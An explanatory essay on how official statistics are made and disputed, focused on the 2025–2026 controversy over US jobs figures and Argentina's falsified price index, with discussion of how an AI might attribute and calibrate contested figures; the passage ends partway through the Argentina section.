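# When an AI Should Defer to Official Statistics That Are Politically Contested

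## How official statistics are made, protected and disputed

Official statistics are figures that a government body produces and publishes under a stated method. Examples include the unemployment rate, the inflation rate, the growth of the economy and the yearly number of deaths. Most countries leave the work to statistical agencies, whose main job is to produce such figures. The United States has thirteen of them, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the figures on jobs and prices. Central banks consider these numbers when setting interest rates, firms use them to plan, and politicians claim credit for them or call them fake.

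People now also encounter official statistics through AI systems. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer 2026 poll of American adults, 11% said they got information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day. A chatbot asked about a disputed figure can repeat the official number, qualify it, or give someone else's instead. Choosing well requires some knowledge of how the number was produced, who could have tampered with it, and what exactly its critics object to.

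### One figure, from interview to revision

At 8:30 a.m. on Friday, 4 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that the unemployment rate in November was 4.0%. The announcement, *The Employment Situation* (2026), is the latest issue of what most people call the jobs report.

The number starts with interviews. Census Bureau staff visit or telephone about 60,000 households a month on behalf of BLS, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* describes the routine: eight monthly interviews per household, spread over 16 months, with questions about one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th. The questions are about work and job search, and BLS does the sorting afterwards. Its rules are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*. Anyone who did any paid work at all that week is employed. A person is unemployed who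 had no work, was available for it, and had made a specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks (people on layoff who expect a recall need not have looked). Everybody else is outside the labour force and drops out of the sum:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) = 6.868 million ÷ 170.505 million = 4.03%

Those millions are estimates that BLS makes by scaling up a survey sample to the whole population. According to the agency's report to Congress, *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. In a labor force of about 170 million, a tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is about 170,000 people, which corresponds to fewer than 50 survey responses.

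Students enter the labour market every June and shops hire every December, so BLS estimates the usual seasonal swing and removes it before publishing the unemployment rate. Without this adjustment, the rate would change for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

Then come revisions, which are planned changes to a published figure as later or fuller data arrive. The unemployment rate gets off lightly: BLS recalculates the seasonal adjustment once a year, for the latest five years, and will next do so on 8 January 2027. The other headline number in the jobs report, the count of jobs on employers' payrolls, moves a great deal more. It comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, many of which answer late. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, puts the average response in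 2024 at about 60% for the first estimate and about 90% for the third, two months later. Once a year BLS also corrects the survey against the states' unemployment insurance records, which cover some 97% of all employment. The auditors followed one month, July 2023, through the whole process:

| When BLS published the estimate | Jobs added in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
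| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

All five numbers are official, and nobody did anything improper to produce them. But an AI that learned one of them from a September 2023 news story would be wrong to give it as the official figure today. An answer that gives a payroll number should include the date of the estimate.

Many official statistics do not use surveys. Death counts, for instance, usually start from registrations, and their typical weakness is that some deaths are never registered.

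### How a figure can be wrong

Had the Census Bureau happened to draw a different 60,000 households, the unemployment rate would have come out slightly different. This is sampling error, and statisticians can calculate its likely size. In a BLS explainer of July 2026 on why a rise of 0.1 points may be no rise at all, the agency works through a month in which the rate had to move by 0.21 points before BLS could tell the change from chance at 90% confidence. The move from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November falls well short of that, which is why the jobs report says that the rate "changed little". From January 2024 to March 2026 only two monthly changes were large enough to count. That is an even poorer haul than it sounds, because a test at 90% confidence raises a false alarm about one time in ten, and two alarms in some 25 comparisons is roughly what one would get if unemployment never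 moved from one month to the next. (It did move, slowly. The rate was 4.5% in November 2025, and over a year such changes add up to something the survey can see.)

The payroll count has the same problem on a larger scale. The 90% margin of error for its monthly change is about 122,000 jobs either way. The published change for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 100,000 to a gain of 100,000.

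Non-response is harder to deal with, because no formula gives its effect. Some households refuse or never come to the door. If they are just like the households that answer, the only effect is a smaller sample. If they are more often out of work, the estimate is too low, and interviewing more willing households does not correct it. GAO found that the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey between 2015 and 2025, and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* gives 64% for the household survey in November 2025, the lowest in recent history. The studies that GAO reviewed found little resulting bias in the unemployment rate, but they stop at 2021, and BLS has not released its own assessments of the employer survey. BLS has also accepted some loss of precision. Until April 2025 it required the household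 survey to be able to detect a change of 0.2 points, and now it requires 0.3. These problems are a good reason to put wider margins around the numbers, but not to think the numbers are too high or too low.

The choice of definition can matter more than either. In November 2026, 5.5 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, because they had not looked for one in the past four weeks or could not have started one. Adding them to both the unemployed and the labour force raises the unemployment rate from 4.0% to 7.0%. BLS publishes the 5.5 million in the same report as the official rate, so someone who says that "real" unemployment is 7% is applying a different definition to the agency's own data. They contradict BLS only if they add that the 4.0% is a lie.

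Falsification means knowingly publishing a wrong number, as Argentina's government did for years with its price index. Critics can look up sampling error, non-response and definitions in public documents, but falsification is concealed, so proof tends to come from insiders or independent data. American payroll figures have an unusually good check because they are compared each year with state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. The comparison would expose an inflated total unless the state records had been falsified too. The unemployment rate has no similar count to check it against, so readers depend much more on the agency's procedures and the people who follow them.

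### What protects an agency

Those procedures are meant to protect professional independence, which is an agency's freedom to choose its methods, release dates and wording without political approval. The international standard is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Agencies should choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", including scientific principles and professional ethics, and publish their sources and methods. They may also comment when others misuse the numbers. The resolution has no means of enforcement, and its preamble says that national laws and institutions have to guarantee the principles.

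Several routine arrangements protect official statistics, each by making one kind of meddling difficult. BLS publishes the jobs report on a schedule that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approves in advance, so a government cannot quietly delay a bad number until after an election. The report is embargoed until 8:30 on the day of release, which limits who can trade on its contents or prepare a story in advance. Because the methods are public, outsiders can notice when one changes without explanation. Career staff, who do not owe their jobs to the party in power, make the technical choices about methods. Outside bodies such as GAO also audit the statistics. GAO's auditors interviewed 14 experts, including former heads of BLS, bankers and academic researchers. All 14 agreed that the jobs report rests on accepted statistical practice, and 12 called its overall accuracy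 acceptable (the other two neither agreed nor disagreed).

US law backs some of this. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires each department head to "enable, support, and facilitate" the work of the department's statistical agencies, and OMB's 2024 Trust Regulation spells out what that involves. But politicians still run the departments that house these agencies. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data At Risk* (2024) found that most, if not all, of the agencies had a significant weakness in at least one of three critical supports. Weak legal protection for their professional autonomy was one of the weaknesses it found.

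The association's follow-up, *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025), found few if any changes to the safeguards on paper, but the administration's behavior around them had changed over the previous year. The administration dismissed the head of BLS. It replaced both the country's chief statistician, a career official, and the Census Bureau's acting head with political appointees who already had other full-time jobs. Congress had given the bureau's director a fixed five-year term to prevent such replacements, but the director had resigned partway through. The administration also closed ten expert advisory committees, and most of the agencies lost between 20% and 30% of their staff. The new report uses the term "statistical integrity safeguards" instead of "professional autonomy" because administrations of both parties had proved sensitive about the latter.

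The strain has continued since, according to the association's midyear findings, which Crosby and Pierson (2026) describe in *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that campaigns against the administration's spending cuts, goes further in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, arguing that there is an effort to politicise federal statistics. The staff losses are well documented, but the motive is an inference, and a weakened agency does not necessarily publish false figures. An agency short of staff will produce later, coarser and less certain figures, and it will be easier to pressure. A claim that someone has pressured it over a particular figure needs separate evidence.

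### Five kinds of dispute

"The official figure is disputed" can describe situations with almost nothing in common.

Some accusations come without evidence. In August 2025 the president dismissed the BLS commissioner after charges that Bowen and colleagues call unfounded. An accusation like that gives no information about the disputed figure, however prominent the accuser, unless it comes with a document, a witness or a discrepancy in the data.

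Interference is political action that changes, delays or suppresses a figure for reasons other than accuracy. Argentina's price index is an extreme case, and much milder cases are harder to judge. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture released its May outlook for farm trade four days late and without language on the effects of tariffs. Bowen and colleagues list this as a possible instance of improper influence, citing reporting by Politico that officials disliked a forecast of a growing trade deficit. Nobody alleges that the forecast itself was changed, so a reader could reasonably keep using the number while distrusting the commentary around it.

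People can disagree in good faith about how to measure something. The gap between unemployment rates of 4.0% and 7.0% is easy to resolve, because one sentence about definitions explains it. Disputes over China's economic growth are much harder, because experts disagree even about whether the official figure is too high or too low.

A government can also withhold a figure or stop producing it. The Department of Agriculture cancelled its yearly survey of food security in 2025. Bowen and colleagues accept that an administration may stop collecting information, provided that it follows the law and an open process, but either way, anyone who wants a current figure is left without one. Figures can also be missing without anyone intending it. No official US unemployment rate exists for October 2025, because nobody did the survey interviews during the government shutdown. An AI that fills the gap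 by averaging the September and November rates has made up a statistic. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) points out that the gap also prevents year-over-year comparisons for October 2026.

The last kind is an official statement that contradicts the scientific consensus, such as a claim on a health department's web page. The page may carry the same government seal as the jobs report, but it need not have a release calendar, a published method or a margin of error, so the reasons for trusting a statistical agency do not apply to it.

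A baseless charge of rigging makes real interference more likely if it leads to the appointment of a pliable new director. Figures produced after the appointment then deserve a closer look than earlier ones.

### Who trusts the numbers

Americans trust official figures less than they did, though how much less depends on the question. AP-NORC found that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell between 2024 and 2026, from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment and from 26% to 18% for inflation. YouGov found that the share who thought all or most government statistics accurate fell from 36% to 23% in the eleven months to February 2026. The decline is smaller when pollsters ask whether people tend to trust federal statistics. SSRS (2026) found a fall from 53% in 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the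 Health of Federal Statistics* reports 55% in June 2025 and 51% in September 2026, a difference within the poll's sampling error.

In 2024, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, according to AP-NORC. In 2026, after a change of president, the figures were 41% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. YouGov found that 20% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans said no government statistics are reliable. But when SSRS asked specifically about federal statistics, the parties were close, with 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tending to trust them, compared with 39% of independents. Many people have no settled view. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 30% rated BLS trustworthy, 21% rated it untrustworthy, and about half chose neither or did not know.

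Much of the swing in trust between 2024 and 2026 must reflect who is in the White House, because no change in survey methods could have made federal information better for Republicans and worse for Democrats. Public distrust is therefore weak evidence about whether a figure is accurate. If an AI gave the unemployment rate less weight because one party had stopped believing it, the AI would have to restore that weight after the next election. An AI also cannot count on its own word to settle the matter. AP-NORC found that 7% of adults put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, compared with 11% for federal agencies.

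### Deference, attribution and calibration

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 somebody asks an AI for last month's unemployment rate.

An AI asked about unemployment can answer, "Unemployment was 4.0% in November." This is deference, because the AI adopts the figure as its own estimate on the strength of who the source is, relying on the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to have done the job properly. It can also answer, "The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a rate of 4.0%." This is attribution, which passes the figure on as the source's claim without adopting it. The difference matters little when the number is undisputed. When the number may be false, attribution is safer, because the sentence stays true even if the figure is wrong. But attribution sometimes evades the question, because a person who wanted to know how many people are out of work learns only what BLS reported.

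An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. A single answer cannot show whether an AI is calibrated, but it can clearly overstate what the data support. For example, "Unemployment fell in November" is too strong if the rate dropped by a tenth of a point, because the survey cannot distinguish a change that small from no change. A better answer would be that the official rate was 4.0%, little changed from October and down from 4.5% a year earlier. If the person seems to be asking how many people want a job but don't have one, the AI should also include the 5.5 million whom the official definition of unemployment leaves out.

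An AI can also err by expressing too much doubt. If it answers, "The official rate is 4.0%, but many people question these figures," it lowers the stated confidence without giving any reason to think the number is less accurate. The person who asked has to guess whether the problem is the sample, the definition or fraud.

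## United States jobs figures, 2025 to 2026: an accusation of rigging without evidence

At 8:30 a.m. on Friday, 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its jobs report for July. It estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs, which is not many, but its revisions to the previous two months were bigger news. BLS cut its estimate of jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and in June from 147,000 to 14,000. These revisions, which BLS called "larger than normal", lowered the estimates by a combined 258,000 jobs.

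President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his posts. He wrote that the July numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" of 2024 to help Kamala Harris. He pointed to overstatements of 818,000 jobs in the figures for March 2024 and 112,000 in those for August and September 2024. He was therefore accusing BLS of making the figures too high under President Biden and too low during his own presidency.

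Biden had indeed appointed McEntarfer. But 86 senators, including JD Vance, now the vice-president, had voted to confirm her, according to *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Her four-year term had begun in January 2024.

Finding a successor took a year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran the agency in the meantime. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. The vote was 51 to 47, but it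 covered dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how senators viewed him. Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Reuters that he was the kind of commissioner the agency had had before.

### How BLS arrives at the payroll number

BLS does not count the country's jobs every month. It measures how fast employment is growing at a sample of workplaces and applies that growth to the previous month's total. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, describes the method from outside the agency (he is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board). The sample has more than 600,000 workplaces, with about a quarter of all payroll jobs. In outline, the sum is:

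jobs this month = jobs last month × (A ÷ B) + forecast for new and closed businesses

A is this month's employment at the workplaces that answered the survey both this month and last month, and B is last month's employment at the same workplaces. BLS does this separately for each narrow industry, weighting each workplace, and then adjusts the result for the season.

BLS needs the forecast because it cannot tell from the survey when businesses open or close. A new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it first hires someone, and a firm that has closed looks the same as one that did not reply. BLS starts by assuming that the workplaces that did not reply grew as fast as those that did. This in effect treats jobs gained at new firms as replacing those lost at closed ones. The resulting estimate has historically been a little too low, so BLS forecasts the remainder from about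 five years of tax records. In the year to March 2025, the forecast accounted for more than 70% of the private job gains that BLS first published.

The monthly change in jobs is also a small difference between two very large numbers. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs, so if A ÷ B is off by one part in a thousand, the monthly change is off by about 159,000 jobs. That is more than twice the gain that BLS reported for July 2025.

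The two monthly revisions come mainly from employers that report late. From 2020 to 2023, on average, 68% of participating employers reported in time for the first estimate, 89% for the second and 93% for the third, according to slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS also recalculates the seasonal adjustment each time. Once a year, it corrects the March total using state unemployment insurance tax records and spreads the difference evenly over the previous eleven months. This corrects the level of employment but cannot show in which month the error arose.

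Career staff do nearly all of this work, including calling employers to check unusual answers. The commissioner sees the estimate only when it is finished, a couple of days before publication, and the White House Council of Economic Advisers receives it the day before publication. Either could leak it, but a commissioner who wanted a different number would have to get the staff to produce one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) keeps a table of every monthly revision to the jobs figures since 1979. Since 2003, the average change from first to third estimate has been 51,000 jobs, regardless of direction. When increases and decreases offset each other, the average is an increase of 8,000. The annual correction has averaged 0.2% of employment over the last ten years. The latest, a preliminary figure in BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), lowers the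 March 2026 total by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027.

### Testing the charge

BLS admitted both of the errors on Trump's list before the election on 5 November 2024. If it had inflated the figures to help Harris, it would be expected to admit the errors only after the election.

The 818,000 figure was a preliminary annual correction for the year to March 2024, which BLS announced that August, during the campaign. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that it was "larger than most recent benchmark revisions", and members of Congress took notice. An agency working for Harris would have had reason to avoid announcing it then. The final correction, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) published in February 2025, after Trump had taken office, was a smaller cut of 598,000.

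The 112,000 comes from the jobs report of 1 November 2024, four days before the election. BLS's table shows that this report lowered the August gain by 81,000 and the September gain by 31,000, which adds up to Trump's number. Its first estimate for October was a gain of 12,000 jobs, the weakest since December 2020. Later revisions raised October to 43,000 and returned September to 255,000, almost exactly its first estimate. The first estimates in the last three reports before the election overstated job growth by a total of 32,000, which is well within the survey's ordinary error.

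The charge about July 2025 needs a different test, because the claim is that BLS hid jobs that existed. If it had, they should have appeared in later figures. After McEntarfer left, BLS revised the July gain from 73,000 to 79,000 and then to 72,000 (see table). Under the acting commissioner, it also revised June from a gain of 14,000 to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly loss in its third estimates since the end of 2020.

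The tax records are also evidence against rigging. BLS builds each month's total on the last, so if it had wrongly deleted 258,000 jobs in the summer of 2025, they would have stayed missing until the count for March 2026, when the annual correction would have restored them. The correction instead removed another 79,000 jobs. That is a net figure, so an overstatement in one month could in principle have offset an understatement in another. But there is no sign of a hidden boom, since corrected employment grew by only about 11,000 jobs a month over the year, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

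Private data offer a quicker but weaker check. ADP, a payroll company, estimated that private employers added 104,000 jobs in July 2025. Recruiting Headlines' *July Employment Reports* presented this as a strong rebound that contrasted with the sharp slowdown in the BLS figures. Part of the contrast arises because BLS's total of 73,000 includes government jobs, which fell that month, while ADP's figure does not. BLS's figure for private employers alone was 83,000, which is 21,000 below ADP's. For comparison, a monthly change in BLS's estimate of total employment had to be about 136,000 to be statistically significant. One month of agreement does not prove much, but the gap would have to be far larger for ADP's figure to be evidence of rigging.

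That leaves the partisan pattern. A BLS that favoured Democrats would publish flattering first estimates under Biden and lower them later, and do the reverse under Trump. Averaging the table's monthly revisions gives this:

| Months | President | Average revision, first to third estimate | Average size, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Trump | +5,000 | 33,000 |
| 2020 | Trump | −60,000 | 130,000 |
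| 2021 | Biden | +159,000 | 181,000 |
| 2022–2024 | Biden | −19,000 | 42,000 |
| 2025 (ten months) | Trump | −57,000 | 57,000 |

Only 2022 to 2024 looks much like what the accusers would predict, and the average overstatement in those years is a small fraction of the survey's margin of error. In 2021 the first estimates made Biden's recovery look much weaker than it was. For November 2021, for example, BLS first reported 210,000 new jobs and eventually revised the figure to 647,000. In 2025 all ten revisions were downward, so the first estimates, which get most of the headlines, had made job growth under Trump look stronger than it was. If someone at BLS had wanted to embarrass him in early July, they could have published the low June figure then instead of announcing 147,000.

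Nobody seems to have rigged the figures for Trump either, though that suspicion deserves the same scrutiny, because a president who has just fired one commissioner over bad numbers might get better ones from the next. In September 2025 BLS announced that it had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* pointed out that this covered only the first two months of Trump's term, so nearly all of the overstatement dated from Biden's. That was convenient for Trump, but the revision was based on state tax records, and the final cut was smaller, at 862,000. The first jobs report after Matsumoto's confirmation was also unexpectedly good, with a gain of 162,000 for August 2026, according to PBS News' *Hiring burst of 162,000 jobs in August puts the focus squarely back* (2026). But by November BLS was reporting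 a loss of 6,000. It had also reported job losses in several months of 2025, and on the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation it made its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

### Big errors and bad intentions

The accusers were right that the errors were large. The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard-based site for reporters, calculated that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had cut the May 2025 job gain by 86% between the first and last monthly estimates, the first cut of more than half since September 2007. Bloom and colleagues ranked the revisions announced in 482 jobs reports since 1985, and this one came 28th. The annual correction that followed, in the BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was more than twice the usual size. Decker finds that it was the largest since 2009 for private jobs.

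The 86% revision sounds worse than it is, because it is a percentage of a small number. The cut of 120,000 jobs was under 0.1% of total employment. The same cut to the 916,000 jobs that BLS first reported for March 2021 would have been a revision of 13%.

Still, 28th out of 482 is unusual, and it is reasonable to ask why. In the report, BLS gave two reasons, late answers from employers and recalculated seasonal adjustments, and its table shows the effect of each. Without seasonal adjustment, the cut to May and June was 182,000. So about 70% of the revision came from the late answers, and the other 76,000 from the seasonal adjustment. The late employers had hired less than the punctual ones. For fraud to explain this, somebody would have had to tamper with employers' returns in a way that the tax records would later confirm.

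A large error supports the charge of rigging only if it is more likely when people cheat than when they are honest. Honestly run surveys with late respondents produce errors like this from time to time, in both directions and under both parties. Someone rigging the figures would have little reason to produce them, since announcing that last month's number was badly wrong attracts attention. When Argentina's government falsified its price index, a lasting gap between the official figures and independent ones revealed it. The American payroll figures undergo such a comparison every year, and in this case it made Trump's economy look slightly worse. Bloom and colleagues write that the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation or incompetence at BLS, and Reuters was still reporting a year later that there was none.

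Researchers disagree a little about whether the errors are getting worse. In *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026) ran statistical tests on the annual corrections from 1965 to 2025 and found no break. They describe the 2025 correction as only slightly outside the normal range of half a percent either way. Decker found that monthly revisions to private payrolls were, on average, more than twice as large in 2020 to 2025 as in 2015 to 2019. Both findings can be right, since they concern different revisions and Decker's baseline was a very quiet period. He also notes that the annual corrections to payrolls are less than half the size of those to GDP, which is attacked far less.

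### What the accusation may have cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the loss of trust using the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks the share of American newspaper articles that contain terms related to economic policy uncertainty. The index averaged 251 from 25 to 31 July 2025 and 378 from 1 to 7 August, a rise of about 50%.

Other events that week may also have raised the index. The revisions were alarming in themselves, and Adriana Kugler announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board on the day of the firing. To account for the revisions, the study looks at how the index moved after earlier revisions of various sizes, which reduces the rise to 118 points. It then uses Google News to estimate how much of the remaining rise was due to the firing. Of the 253 articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or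 BLS, so the study attributes 18.6% of those 118 points, or 22 points, to the firing.

To turn 22 points into dollars, the study borrows an estimate from 2016 that a 90-point rise lasting a month goes with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. It applies that percentage to the whole economy and scales it down to a week:

$31,098 billion × 1.1% × (22 ÷ 90) × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ $19.3 billion

BLS had a budget of $704 million that year. The study rounds the loss to $20 billion, or about $25 for every $1 spent on the agency.

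The direction of this result is believable, but the number is very soft. An alternative way of counting articles, which compares mentions of McEntarfer with mentions of Kugler, gives $73 billion. The preferred count has a problem too. An article containing "Bureau of Labor Statistics" and "uncertainty" may have been about the dismal jobs report, with the firing mentioned in passing or not at all. Factory output also tends to swing more than the rest of the economy, so applying its percentage to all of GDP probably overstates the loss. And the $25 is not what the country would gain from another dollar for BLS, because it divides the damage from one bad week by the budget for a whole year. The authors think their estimate is conservative, since BLS statistics are useful in many ways that it leaves out. (One of them is Groshen, the former commissioner, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. Two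 others work at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank.)

This suggests that baseless doubt about official statistics has a cost, though nobody can say whether that cost was nearer to $2 billion or $70 billion. None of this bears on whether the July figure was accurate.

### The survey really is getting weaker

While Trump was accusing BLS of fraud, the agency had more ordinary problems, and these do affect accuracy.

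Fewer employers now take part in the employer survey. Its response rate, which counts every employer in the sample, including those that refuse to join, fell from 62% to 42% in ten years. Nearly all employers that join still report eventually, but they report later. Pinheiro and Quinlan put the share of their reports that arrive in time for the first estimate at just above 55% recently, compared with an average of 68% for 2020 to 2023. The first estimate therefore rests on less information than it used to, so large revisions should be less surprising.

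Decker's analysis of the annual corrections is more worrying. The forecast for new and closed businesses accounted for an average of 82% of the error in the large corrections of 2009, 2010 and 2012, but only 14% in the 2025 correction. The rest came mostly from the survey, either because the employers that answer differ from those that don't, or because what they tell BLS does not match their tax records, and more late answers will not fix that. BLS has been improving the forecast. Since January 2026 it has used each month's survey results in the forecast, a change it had tried twice before and explained publicly.

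BLS is also short of staff. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026, and that most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level. Lack of resources also led BLS to shrink the sample of prices used to calculate the inflation rate and to stop publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Groshen also worries about a new job category that removes protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. If the administration puts statisticians in it, they will be easier to fire. No one has reported this happening, but it would matter more than the choice of commissioner, because Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee in the building and that career staff would approve any change of method.

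The 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 left gaps in some series but not others. BLS had to leave out the unemployment rate for October 2025 and the monthly inflation rates for October and November. It did publish the October payroll figure, though late, because employers keep records and could report them afterwards. BLS first reported a loss of 105,000 jobs, then revised it to a loss of 173,000. An AI that has learned that "the October 2025 jobs data are missing" will therefore be wrong about payrolls.

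The results can still be good despite all these problems, and the latest annual correction was smaller than average. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* noted how little attention it got.

### What an AI should have answered, and what it should answer now

If someone asked an AI on 2 August 2025 how many jobs the economy had added in July, it should have given the official first estimate of about 73,000, give or take roughly 136,000, and said that BLS had sharply revised down its figures for May and June. It should have left out the president's accusation unless the person asked about it, because the accusation gave no reason to expect a different number.

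An AI asked whether the figures were rigged should have said that Trump had offered no evidence, that BLS attributed the revisions to late reports and seasonal adjustment, and that BLS had announced before the 2024 election the errors he cited from that year. All of this was already public. But no tax records yet covered the summer of 2025, so the AI should have called the charge about July unsupported and unlikely rather than disproved. It could have added that the dismissal was a reason to watch how BLS behaved under its next commissioner, but that this was different from doubting a report published before the dismissal.

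By December 2026, sixteen months have passed and there is still no evidence of rigging, so an AI can be firmer, answering "no" and explaining why. BLS's third estimate for July 2025 was 72,000, almost the same as the first, and the tax records suggest that hiring over the following months was, if anything, a little weaker than BLS had reported. The AI should still look up the monthly figures before quoting them. Many news stories from August 2025 give a gain of 14,000 jobs for June, but BLS revised that to a loss a month later and recalculated the whole period again in February 2026.

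The figure of 6,000 jobs lost in November 2026 is also the best available estimate, and an AI should adopt it as such, while saying that it is preliminary and too small to distinguish from no change. If the person wants to know why the figure might change, it helps to mention how many employers have yet to reply.

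## Argentina and Greece: a falsified price index and a statistician prosecuted for his figures

President Trump offered no evidence for his charge that American statisticians had rigged the jobs figures. Critics of Argentina's government made a similar charge about its inflation figures from 2007 onwards, and they were right, because for nearly nine years the government published an inflation rate far below the real one. Greece also published false figures for its budget deficit. In 2010 a new chief statistician, Andreas Georgiou, corrected them, and Greek prosecutors pursued him over it for years.

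### The takeover of Argentina's price index

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, produces the country's consumer price index, which in 2007 covered only greater Buenos Aires. Inflation had reached 12.3% in 2005, and the government did not want to lower it by slowing the economy.

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) traces the takeover of INDEC back to 2006. The government was already controlling prices and organising boycotts of some retailers, and it pressed INDEC's staff to change their methods to lower measured inflation. It asked which shops the price collectors visited. It wanted the index to give less weight to goods whose prices were rising fast, and to use a product's controlled price even when the shop had none to sell. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, also tried to obtain detailed records that the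 law kept confidential.

In January 2007 INDEC's director announced that Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, would visit for a month to check the latest estimates. By February the government had fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, and put Paglieri in her place. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. The director resigned in March, and in July the government fired Cynthia Pok, who ran the national household survey. INDEC stopped publishing several components of the index and announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were. Employees went on strike and told the public what had happened, and in January 2008 their wages were cut.

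The government then targeted people who published other inflation figures. In February 2011 Moreno demanded that private consultants disclose their methods, and most refused. The government fined some of them 500,000 pesos, and when a judge rejected the fines, it sent letters threatening criminal prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began publishing an average of the private estimates under their own names. Bevacqua, who had helped set up a rival index after her dismissal, faced criminal and civil charges from 2011. A judge cleared her in the criminal case four years later, according to Amstat News' *Argentine Mathematician Cleared on Charges of Publishing Alternative Price Indexes* (2015). Another judge charged Moreno with abuse of power for pursuing the estimators, calling his actions "nothing other than an effort to silence" them, according to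 the American Statistical Association's *Update on Argentina*.

### Measuring inflation from supermarket websites

Despite the fines, an economist in the United States could collect Argentine prices online. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) describes software that recorded the price of every product for sale on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain, every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The software did the same for one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

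Turning those prices into an inflation rate takes three steps. Within each category of goods, such as milk, Cavallo divided each product's price by its price the day before and took the geometric mean of the ratios:

change in category = (ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ)^(1/n)

(With a geometric mean, one price that doubles and another that halves cancel out.) He then multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for the category. Finally he averaged the categories, giving each the weight that it had in the official index:

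supermarket index = Σ (official weight of category ÷ sum of weights) × category index

Cavallo compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods, mainly food, drink and household products. Since the weights were INDEC's own, a large and lasting gap had to come mostly from the prices. These are the average annual inflation rates for three of the countries:

| Country | Online prices | Official index |
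|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The online and official averages were also nearly identical in Brazil and Colombia. Without those other countries the study would prove much less, because INDEC could have replied that online prices simply rise faster. Venezuela is a useful check in particular, since it shows that the method copes with high inflation. (For Venezuela Cavallo had to leave out the official weights, because he could not sort the products into the official categories.)

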